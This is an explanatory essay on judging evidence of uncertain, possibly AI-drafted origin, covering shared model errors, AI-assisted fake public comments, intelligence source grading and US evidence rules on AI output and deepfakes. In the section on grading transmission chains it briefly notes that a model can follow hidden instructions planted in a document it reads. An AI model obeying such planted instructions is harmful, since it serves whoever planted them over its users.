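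Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They put a claim and its opposite to two models separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have shared an error. A regulator could ask two systems whether an inspector's notes support "tested" and, in a separate session, whether they support "not tested". The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

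How much the models' errors overlap depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026), all 17 models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of hard mathematics problems. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Newer models make fewer errors, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest they may share more of the errors that remain.

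Shared model errors also make identical mistakes weaker evidence of copying. If two people's reports contain the same odd mistake, such as the same wrong serial number, an investigator would normally infer that one copied the other or that both copied a third report. But if both people used a language model, they might have made the same mistake without seeing each other's work. The reports would still not be independent, but an accusation of collusion could be wrong.

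### Public comments in bulk

Regulators who invite public comments face the problem of common origin on a much larger scale. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy software. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. It is unclear how CiviClick used AI in the campaign.

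The agency's staff became suspicious and, according to Planning Magazine, reviewed the language and metadata of the emails, then contacted about 175 of the senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them. The agency said this was too little to draw a definite conclusion. It is considering a system that requires human verification. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes lawmakers' request for an investigation.

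Even if the people who replied were typical, three denials in five replies are consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the comments being false. The comments' effect on the vote is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times wrote that they "almost certainly" influenced it, but the board had also heard from about 250 people at its meeting, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

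Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* and the Sierra Club both cite the Los Angeles Times, so their agreement with it about CiviClick's role is not independent confirmation. CiviClick's chief executive separately put the number of messages at more than 20,000, but he had a commercial reason to make the campaign sound large.

In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a federal proposal on 401(k) retirement accounts and found similar problems. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's findings, reports that the comments apparently came from five templates and that some carried the names of dead people. Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the supposed senders, and in five cases the person or their family denied sending the comment. Nobody has established who ran the campaign.

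Sometimes the count of documents is wrong. Until September 2026, the comment form on Regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments on proposed rules, let anyone who attached a file enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999. The site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested the form and raised one total from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). News reports had cited about 500,000 comments on a proposal to change federal grant rules, for which the site showed 496,606 received but only 164,654 posted.

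The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, 2026, and later relabeled the total to show that it includes unpublished comments, but did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad also warn that a large gap doesn't prove manipulation, because some agencies post one copy of a form letter to stand for thousands.

### What a count can still show

How much weight an agency should give the number of comments depends on the question it is trying to answer. If the question is factual, such as how many deaths a furnace rule would prevent, 20,000 copies of one argument should count as one argument. A single comment from a plumber who has priced the conversion of 30 houses contains new observations and deserves more attention. US law is consistent with this approach. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter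 presented", as the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory agency, explains in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). The Act does not require them to consider how many comments they received, according to Marcum and Paine (2026) in *How Many Comments is a Lot*.

If the question is what people want, identical wording matters much less. A thousand people who each choose to sign a form letter have expressed a thousand opinions, as they would by signing a petition, whether a person or a machine drafted the letter. An author at the Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, argues that agencies should take such expressions of public views more seriously. That argument depends on the signatures being real. ACUS recommends software that removes duplicates and encourages campaigns to put many signatures on one comment,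 which would let agencies count supporters and arguments separately.

Even a count of real signatures doesn't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to take part. CiviClick's chief executive said the South Coast campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If all 20,000 messages were genuine and came from different people, at most 4% of those contacted had sent one. A company with a large enough contact list could probably produce 20,000 messages whether or not most residents opposed the rules, so the count's likelihood ratio for majority opposition is close to 1. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who handled public comments, acknowledge that a high total can be a "social barometer". It shows that a proposal has attracted unusual attention or an unusually well-organized campaign.

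An agency can estimate how many comments are genuine by contacting a random sample of the listed senders. About 100 replies would give the share to within roughly 10 percentage points. At South Coast's response rate of 3%, staff would have to contact about 3,500 people, and those who never sent a comment might be less likely to answer, or more likely to answer angrily. Asking senders to confirm their comments when they submit them would be cheaper and would avoid that bias.

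## How intelligence services grade sources and where unknown origin fits

Unlike an air quality agency, which can write to the people named on its comments, an intelligence analyst usually can't contact an informant abroad. An officer closer to the source therefore often grades the report before the analyst reads it. Many services use the Admiralty Code, which Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. The code has a grade for sources that nobody can assess, so it might seem to suit documents of unknown origin.

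### Two judgments, twelve grades

An intelligence officer gives the source a letter from A to F for reliability and the information a number from 1 to 6 for credibility. Under NATO's rules, she rates the two independently and then writes them side by side. Probably true information from a usually reliable source is B2. If the same source reports something whose truth she can't judge, the report is B6.

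ETURWG's *STANAG 2511*, a page from a working group on representing uncertainty, reproduces NATO's definitions of January 2003. In shortened form they are:

| Grade | Label | When the officer should give it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has succeeded before, but some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used the source occasionally and has some confidence in it |
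| D | Not usually reliable | The source has been unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The source has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | The service has not used the source before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The information certainly comes from a different source than existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | The source may not be independent, but earlier reports make the information likely enough |
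| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is lacking, but the information fits the target's known behavior |
| 4 | Doubtful | The information tends to conflict with known behavior |
| 5 | Improbable | The information contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with known behavior |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The officer knows nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 come last in their lists, but they aren't the worst grades. An E source has a bad record, while an F source has no record and may turn out to be excellent. If an E source's reports have no connection with the truth, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst can ignore them. For an F source, she has to average over the good and bad sources it might be, which gives a ratio above 1 as long as new sources generally do better than chance. An analyst who treats F as worse than E therefore discards evidence.

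Grade F only partly fits a document with an unidentified author. The label applies, but the definition covers only sources that the service has never used, and the author of an unsigned document may have worked with the service for years. F also leaves out what the analyst knows about the possible authors. In the valve example, knowing the mix of authors and their error rates was enough to give the entry a ratio of 3.3.

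### Problems with the definitions

*A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos, 2012) points out that one item can earn two different numbers. Under the definitions, a report that several sources support but that contradicts earlier information is both a 1 and a 5. Several sources can also agree on something false, so confirmation doesn't guarantee truth. The letters depend on how the source performed in the past and ignore the conditions in which it is reporting now.

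Besombes and colleagues propose numerical scores instead. Each source gets a reliability between 0 and 1, which is also the starting score of each report it sends. An operator then judges how far one report confirms or contradicts another, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the reports' scores rise or fall accordingly. Software groups similar reports so the operator doesn't have to compare them all. The operator has to judge each pair in both directions, because rain last night implies a wet road but a wet road doesn't imply rain.

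Even with this model, the numerical grade is a poor defense against the inventions a drafting tool is most likely to produce. Grades 3, 4 and 5 measure how well a report fits what the service already believes. A drafting tool's inventions tend to be typical, as with the valve entries, so they fit and get a 3 or better, while a true report of something unexpected gets a 4 or a 5.

Uncertain origin also makes a grade of 1 hard to justify, because the officer must be certain that the information comes from a different source than other reports of the same claim. If one report might repeat another, or the same tool might have invented the claim in both, the highest grade she can give is 2.

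### How people use the grades

Officers often fail to judge the source and the information separately. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a 1968 study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half the reports carried grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is natural, since a good source's reports are more often true. But when about three-quarters of graded reports get the same grade, it does little to help an analyst choose between them.

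Baker and Mace later compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the course's official answers. The letters differed about 15% of the time and the numbers about 49%. They also designed a flow chart of simple questions to guide the officers to the right grade, but it did not help.

Samet tested how 37 US Army captains finishing an intelligence course read the grades, giving them the same tasks in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task they saw 100 pairs of reports with different grades and chose the report in each pair that was more likely to be true. In another they estimated the probability that a report with each grade was true. Each captain's probabilities were fairly steady between sessions, but different captains gave the same grade very different probabilities. Answers to the two tasks also conflicted in about a third of cases. For example, a captain might choose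 an A3 report over a C1 report and then give A3 the same probability as C1, or a lower one.

About three-quarters of the captains treated the letter and number as closely linked, and the number had much more influence on how true they thought a report was. Samet had excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions for giving incoherent answers, so his results probably understate the confusion.

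David Mandel and colleagues showed analysts the same grades twice and reported in 2023 that the analysts' judgments were less stable when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1.

Two larger experiments have since cast doubt on that result. In the first, 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) judged grades with no report attached. Each judged A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus two partly matching grades, either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They rated everything except trustworthiness twice, so the researchers could measure how much each person's answers changed. In the second experiment, 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States did the same tasks.

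Better letters and better numbers raised the ratings by similar amounts overall, and a good number helped more when the letter was also good. The main exception was trustworthiness, where people generally gave the letter more weight, even though the question was about the information and not its source. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more accurate than A5, while the public showed no clear difference. In both groups, perceived accuracy was the most consistent predictor of whether people would use a piece of information.

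Answers changed least for partly matching grades. Among the analysts, they changed most for A1 and E5, where the letter and number agree, the opposite of the 2023 result. The researchers attributed the difference to the earlier formula for measuring change, which tended to give lower error scores to answers near the ends of the scale, where people usually put A1 and E5. When they applied their own formula to the 2023 data, the average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23 for conflicting ones and 0.20 for partly matching ones.

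Their formula slightly penalizes answers near the ends of the scale, so it may be biased in the opposite direction. A fairer test compares C3 with A5 and E1, because people tend to put all three near the middle. In the 2023 data, answers for C3 were significantly more stable than answers for E1, but not significantly more stable than answers for A5. It is therefore still uncertain whether a conflict between letter and number makes judgments less stable.

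The analysts and the public gave similar results, which suggests that professional experience has little effect on how people read the code. But only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales, so people who use them daily might do better.

### Grading an AI-drafted report that an officer signs

Suppose an officer graded B for reliability signs a report that a truck left a depot on Tuesday night. She watched the depot and made notes, and an AI system drafted the report from them. The report's reliability grade depends on what the reader counts as the source.

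If the source is the officer, the grade is B, because she was there, has a good record and answers for the report. But she earned that grade with reports she wrote herself. She is still as observant and honest as before, though the AI system now does some of the writing. If the draft left out a doubt that was in her notes, the reader could not tell from the grade.

If a language model is treated as the source, its grade is F, meaning its reliability cannot be judged, unless someone has tested that version. The model did not observe the reported event, so its grade can describe only how faithfully it turns notes into text.

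The service can also treat the whole process as the source, meaning the officer, her notes, the model and her check of the draft. This also starts at F, because the service has never used the combination before. It is the most accurate choice, since the reader receives what the whole process produced. But it requires the most work, because a new model or a change in the officer's habits requires a new record.

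Invented figures can show how much the choice matters. Suppose the officer's notes record a departure 80% of the time when a truck left and 8% of the time when none did, the same rates as the inspectors in the valve example. If a statement is in the notes, the model keeps it 95% of the time, and if it isn't, the model adds it 5% of the time. When the officer checks the draft against her notes, she corrects four in five of the model's errors.

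| How the report came about | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The officer watched the depot and wrote the report herself | 10 |
| She watched, the model drafted and she checked the draft against her notes | 9.0 |
| She watched, the model drafted and she signed without reading | 6.3 |
| Nobody watched, the model wrote what usually happens and she signed | 2 |

In the last row, the model has the same error rates as the drafting tool in the valve example. All four reports carry the same signature, so a reader who relies on the officer's B grade would give each a ratio of 10. Using AI lowers the ratio only slightly if the officer checks the draft carefully. But if the reader believes she normally checks and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody watched the depot, the ratio falls from 9.0 to 6.6.

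The old letter could also be too low, because software that notices when the times in the officer's notes don't match those on her photographs might make her reports better. The service can find out only by comparing the new reports with what happened, which takes time. Even if the first 20 reports it checks are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### Grading every link in the chain

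A service can grade each person or system that handled a claim, rather than a single source. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts a method from Islamic scholarship for AI systems in which one program extracts a claim from a document, another summarizes it and a third uses the summary to answer a question. After Muhammad died in 632, people passed on sayings attributed to him, and some were distorted or invented. Scholars recorded each saying with its *isnād*, the chain of people who had transmitted it, and kept biographical records grading each transmitter's honesty and precision.

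In Raja's system, a chain gets the grade of its weakest transmitter. If part of the chain is missing, the claim can't be graded above "weak", however good the known transmitters are. A new version of a model starts without a grade. Each transmitter has separate grades for separate subjects, since a model that is accurate on historical dates may make mistakes with equations. Agreement between two chains can raise a claim's grade only if they share no transmitters and at least one is good enough by itself.

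The system rates the content separately as consistent with the information it already holds, contradictory or unverifiable. In the depot example, the officer has a good grade and the model has none, which puts the report in the second-highest tier. If the content is consistent, the system releases the report with a warning. If it is contradictory or unverifiable, a person reviews the report first. An obvious gap in the record between the officer's notes and the final text would lower the report to "weak". That gives officers a reason to record their use of AI, but only if someone notices the gap, and the chain looks complete if nobody knows that a model was involved.

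Raja also separates honest mistakes from manipulation. A model can be precise and still follow hidden instructions planted in a document it reads. The Admiralty Code grades a source on both weaknesses with a single letter. Icard has proposed a grid for intelligence reports that makes a similar distinction. It classifies sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and content as true, indeterminate or false.

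The weakest-link rule is too generous, because errors accumulate along a chain. The model has a ratio of 19 (95% divided by 5%) as a source about the officer's notes, and the officer has a ratio of 10 as a source about the truck. The rule would therefore give the report she signed without reading a ratio of 10, but its actual ratio is only 6.3. Raja accepts that passing a claim twice through the same error-prone step is worse than passing it once, but the software doesn't yet account for this.

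Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, after planting errors in them. It held back every claim whose chain included a rejected transmitter, which the rule guarantees if the software works. Working out the transmitters' grades from audits was a harder test. The system got three of the four right but could not grade the one with the highest error rate, because that transmitter appeared too rarely. An agency could have the same trouble with a model that its officers use only occasionally. The system released at most 4.8% of claims because its content checker marked most ordinary prose as unverifiable, which prevented a fair comparison with a simpler method.

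### What sourcing standards require for AI

US intelligence agencies also describe their sources in words. The 2015 directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analytic reports to include citations, descriptions of sources and summary statements about them. A newer standard, ICS 206-01, covers publicly available information, commercial data and open-source intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence signed it on December 2, 2024, and published it through the release page *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025).

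ICS 206-01 replaced a 2017 version and, according to Pangea Research, set citation requirements for AI for the first time. The requirements cover machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. Federal News Network reports that agencies must also cite commercial services that use AI. MeriTalk, a trade publication, attributes the change to the rapid growth of open-source data and reporting over the past decade.

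Babel Street, a software company, reproduces the standard's example description of a generative AI source. The description names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on the city of Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*. From the prompt, a reader can tell that the analyst asked for a general account and supplied no observations, but not whether the citations are real. The example omits the model's version and the name of anyone who checked the output, which would both help a reader decide how far to rely on the output.

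An analyst can follow these rules only when she knows that AI was used. If a foreign partner sends her a report without mentioning that a model drafted it, she will cite the partner. NATO's 2003 definitions, and the 2016 revision that researchers used in the recent experiments, predate ChatGPT. The 2003 wording doesn't make clear whether a new version of a model counts as a source that the service "has used in the past" or as a new one.

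### Tying the grades to likelihood ratios

Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single number, the probability that a report is true given everything the service knows, including the source's record. Irwin and Mandel argued in 2019 that rigid scales hide analysts' subjective judgments without improving them. They also recommended numeric probabilities, along with discussion among colleagues, fresh evaluation when new information arrives and a list of questions for analysts to ask about each item. Mandel and Irwin later suggested collecting several people's judgments and combining them.

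A probability removes the disagreement over what "probably true" means, but it can mislead an analyst who combines several reports, because it already reflects the earlier evidence. Suppose earlier reports put the odds of a claim at 1 to 4, and a new report has a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%, and the officer passes that figure on. If the analyst mistakes it for the strength of the new report alone, she will multiply her own odds of 1 to 4 by 2.5 and get 38%, counting the earlier doubts twice. The Admiralty Code's number can cause the same error, since it too depends on earlier reports. An analyst who has her own prior odds needs the new report's likelihood ratio.

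A source's letter grade reflects its record, which usually shows how often its reports turned out to be right. That depends partly on how likely the claims were to begin with, so the record alone doesn't give a likelihood ratio. If 80% of a source's reports were right, the odds that a report was right are 4 to 1. That implies a likelihood ratio of 4 if the claims were 50% likely beforehand, 16 if they were 20% likely and only 1.7 if they were 70% likely.

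A source that reports the obvious can thus get a high letter while adding little information. In a plant where staff test nine valves in ten, 95% of the drafting tool's "tested" entries would be right, which might get it an A, although its ratio is still 2. To convert letters fairly, a service would have to record how likely each claim looked before the report arrived and know about events that the source could have reported but didn't.

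*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) presents another approach, a formal procedure that treats the information's credibility as the main dimension and then adjusts it for the source's reliability. This could suit documents of unknown origin, because the analyst can begin without knowing the author. However, the initial credibility grade would still favor fabrications that sound typical.

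There is some evidence that users would accept grades that stand for ratios. Meeland and Rhyne found in 1967 that people's confidence in a report fell by a nearly constant proportion with each step down the number scale. This was an average, though, and Samet found that individuals differed widely, so a service that adopted ratios would have to print them next to the letters rather than expect readers to supply their own. B might stand for a ratio between 10 and 30, for example.

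The grade F can't have a fixed ratio, because a first-time informant and an unsigned web form are unknown in different ways. A service could instead check a sample of past documents that arrived by the same route and publish their average ratio with a range. An analyst given a ratio of "about 3, possibly anywhere from 1 to 10" can use it in her calculation and see whether the range affects her decision.

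## How courts decide whether to admit and trust such evidence

A trial judge either admits a document or keeps it out, and the jurors weigh whatever she admits, normally without hearing a number from anyone. She can't attach a ratio of "about 3" for them to use, as an intelligence service can for its analysts.

Suppose a warehouse fire injures a delivery driver, who sues the warehouse's owner. The fire inspector's files contain an unsigned, printed letter from a month before the fire, saying that pallets are blocking the east door. Nobody can find the author. The driver wants the jury to read the letter as proof that the door was blocked, but the owner says a rival company's chatbot wrote it.

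### From Rule 901 to the jury

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and most states have similar rules. Under Rule 901, the party offering an item has to show that it is what they claim it is, for example by calling a witness who knows the item or by pointing to its distinctive features. Rule 902 waives this step for some items, such as newspapers and sealed public records. The judge then applies the other rules of admissibility. Even after the judge admits an item, the jurors can conclude that it is fake.

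Rule 901 tests authenticity, and the proponent chooses which claim about the evidence he has to support. If the driver says only that the letter is a complaint the inspector received in March, the clerk who opened the mail can confirm it. If he says that a warehouse employee wrote it, he needs more evidence, such as a detail in the letter that only employees knew. The first claim satisfies Rule 901 but gives the jurors no reason to think the writer had seen the door.

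Rule 901 requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is genuine. The judge asks whether reasonable jurors could conclude that it is, and she doesn't have to believe it herself. On most other questions of admissibility, she has to be persuaded on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose she thinks there is only a 30% chance that an employee wrote the letter, but accepts that a sensible juror could be more impressed by its details and put the chance above 50%. The jurors would see the letter under Rule 901 but not under the stricter test.

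Relevance is even easier to establish. Under Rule 401, an item is relevant if it makes a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. This means that any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough, so a complaint with a ratio of 2 is relevant.

Courts sometimes apply the lower test where the higher one belongs, as Judge Jesse Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Furman chairs the committee that drafts amendments to the rules, and in May 2026 its members voted unanimously to recommend publishing a change to Rule 104, which covers these preliminary decisions. The new text would require the proponent to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence unless another rule provides otherwise. To show relevance, the proponent would only need to persuade the judge that jurors could reasonably find the item relevant.

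The letter's biggest obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which generally bars out-of-court statements when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true. The rule covers statements by persons, so a machine's own output is not hearsay, as the Google Earth case showed. If the owner is right that a machine wrote the letter, he would lose his best objection to it, though he could still argue that a chatbot's invention proves nothing about the door. But the driver can't show that a machine wrote the letter, and an unknown person's statement doesn't easily fit an exception to the hearsay rule. A judge would probably exclude the letter as proof that the door was blocked.

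The judge might admit the letter for another purpose. If the inspector had sent the owner a copy before the fire, the driver could offer it to show that the owner had a warning. Its authorship would then matter much less, because even a complaint written by a chatbot would have given the owner a reason to check the door.

### Draft Rule 707 for AI output without an expert

An expert witness who relies on an AI system must satisfy Rule 702, which requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover a technician who runs a facial recognition program and prints the match without knowing how the program works. To close this gap, the committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert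 testimony coming from a person.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether courts should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to explain it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because a party might read the rule as permission to do without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, who wrote "Machine Testimony", rejected a similar criticism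 by pointing out that "the status quo already allows this."

Roth has the better of that exchange, since a rule that adds conditions can hardly make such evidence easier to admit than having no clear conditions at all. The committee nevertheless answered the criticism in a redraft in May 2026. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The proponent has to establish four things:

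- the evidence will help the jurors
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it reflects a reliable application of them to the case

The proponent ordinarily needs an expert to show that the evidence is reliable. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, and the proponent must give the other side reasonable notice.

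Under the committee's explanatory note, judges should ask whether anybody has tested the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether its records would let someone reproduce the result. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not met the burden, though studies showing a low error rate can overcome this. This exception is sensible because a likelihood ratio depends on how often the system is right, whether or not anyone understands it.

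The redraft would still miss many of the documents that trouble regulators. The rule would apply if an insurer offered an AI system's estimate that a valve had a 4% chance of failing, since an engineer would need expertise to make the same estimate. It probably wouldn't cover the drafting tool's entry "safety valve tested", which is an ordinary statement of fact, even though the tool had no data from the valve. It would not help with the warehouse letter either, because reporting a blocked door takes no expertise and nobody can show that AI produced the letter.

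No version of Rule 707 is in force. The committee decided in May not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts had examined it that fall. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that represents corporations and defense lawyers, says the October 2026 symposium is meant to evaluate whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary. The outlook for both seems poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. If the committee revived the redraft, it would need another round of public comment, and a draft published in August 2027 would normally take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

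### Draft Rule 901(c) for suspected fabrication

Rule 707 applies when a party acknowledges that a machine produced its evidence. Because a forger won't acknowledge this, the committee has a separate working draft, Rule 901(c), for items that the opposing party believes someone fabricated with generative AI.

Under the draft, the opponent must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI fabricated all or part of the item. If the opponent does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. The opponent must also give notice before trial, so that the proponent has time to respond.

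The shift takes part of the decision away from the jurors. Under the present rule, a judge who thinks a recording is only 40% likely to be genuine must still let the jurors consider it if reasonable people could find it genuine. Under the draft, she must exclude it once the opponent has met his burden. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the item, which is usually enough for Rule 901, would ordinarily no longer be enough either, because the committee thinks such a witness can sincerely mistake a good fake for the real thing.

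A bare allegation of forgery wouldn't trigger any of this. The committee did not want every party who offers a video to have to spend time and money proving it is real just because an opponent called it a deepfake. The allegation is also poor evidence of forgery. A warehouse owner with blocked exits would call the letter a fake whether or not it was one, so his claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Federal courts already exclude some general demonstrations of how easy forgery is. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration that anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case.

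The first step would be hard to apply to a written document. If the owner runs the warehouse letter through a detector and it is flagged, that may support a finding that a machine composed the prose. But an employee who saw the pallets could have asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint, and the letter would then be genuine despite its mixed origin. The draft applies to items that AI fabricated "in whole or in part", and a lawyer could argue that polishing counts, though the committee's note describes the target as an inauthentic item.

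When nobody can establish origin, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the owner has only a suspicion, he fails at the first step, and the ordinary rules apply. If he finds out that the rival has been sending invented complaints about other warehouses, he probably has enough to shift the burden. The driver then has to show that the letter is genuine, and he can't, because he doesn't know who wrote it.

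### What federal judges have encountered

The committee has postponed Rule 901(c) partly because judges rarely encounter the problem. At its request, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses, a rate of 45%. The results are in the agenda book for the committee's May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

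| Question | Judges who had faced a deepfake challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 15 | 914 |
| Did or would require an initial showing from the challenger | 8 of 17 (47%) | 745 of 905 (82%) |
| Want the authenticity rules amended | 5 of 15 (33%) | 487 of 889 (55%) |

The 17 in the second row include two judges who skipped the question about their experience. Of the other 15, ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Only four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the case, and one of those disputes turned out to be about a zoomed-in clip.

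These numbers are good evidence that few litigants are raising deepfake challenges in federal court, but weaker evidence that deepfakes are rare there, because a successful fake would draw no challenge. One judge described a case in which an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors dropped the charges without giving a reason on the docket, and the truth came out in court only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The survey also defined a deepfake as an image, video or audio recording, so its results don't cover letters and reports.

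The judges' comments suggest that the draft's first step would be stricter than some of them expect. Of the 679 who explained what showing they would require, 42% wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, but 35% would accept an argument that gave a reason for suspicion. Only 3% would require expert evidence.

### The rival proposals

The case for leaving the rules alone is that courts have always dealt with forgers and judges can punish parties who submit fakes. This view has some support from the survey, but its weakness is that the low test in Rule 901 leaves jurors to detect fakes. Participants in a study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier did slightly worse than chance at telling real items from AI-generated ones, so the researchers want courts to apply a stricter test once a party raises a specific doubt. Their proposal resembles Rule 901(c) and has the same problem with the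 warehouse letter, where the driver would lose as soon as the stricter test applied.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules can handle forgeries and experts who use AI, but he sees a gap in how they treat testimony by ordinary witnesses. According to his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. If a neighbor had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude it. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, which would then be admissible only under an exception.

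Of all these proposals, Bellin's deals best with unknown origin at the outset. The letter would be hearsay whether an employee or a chatbot wrote it, so the judge wouldn't have to find out which, and the owner could no longer undermine his own objection by blaming a machine. Origin would matter again when the judge considered the hearsay exceptions, because several of them rest on human traits. Courts admit certain statements against the speaker's own interest, for instance, but a judge can't trust a statement on that ground if its author may be software. The residual exception would suit the letter better, since it lets a judge admit a statement that no other exception covers if the circumstances and any corroboration make it trustworthy. A photograph of pallets against the east door would help the driver under that exception, whoever wrote the letter.

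| Approach | What the judge has to decide about the letter | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Whether jurors could find it to be what the driver claims, and whether it is hearsay | Passes Rule 901 but fails the hearsay rule, except as proof of a warning |
| Draft Rule 707 | Whether it is AI output that would otherwise need an expert | The rule doesn't apply |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Whether the owner has specific evidence of fabrication | Without it, the existing rules apply; with it, the driver loses |
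| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | Whether a party has raised a specific doubt | Similar to Rule 901(c) |
| Bellin | Whether an exception to the hearsay rule fits | Excluded unless something corroborates it |

### Two recent answers, from Iowa and Canada

On October 9, 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court applied ordinary evidence rules to a video of unknown origin in *State v. Amyda*, which Brown (2026) summarizes in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. The police never found the device that recorded it and could not reconstruct the file's history. The defendant argued that AI could have fabricated the video and that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made.

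The court upheld his conviction. The woman had recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held this was enough to support a finding that the video was genuine. The defense lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

The court was right to give those details weight. A stranger with a video generator wouldn't have known them, so they rule out most possible forgers and allow the evidence to be stronger than it could be without them. They don't rule out someone who knew both people or had photographs of them. The result would have been the same under draft Rule 901(c), because the defense would have failed at the first step. If the defendant had produced specific evidence, such as proof that he was abroad at the time, the two tests could have given different results.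 The woman's recognition of the scene might still have satisfied Iowa's rule, but the committee's draft ordinarily treats that kind of recognition as insufficient.

Eleven days later, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital evidence. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that it provides checklists for acknowledged, unacknowledged and indirect AI evidence. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), a criminal defense lawyer's summary, explains these three categories.

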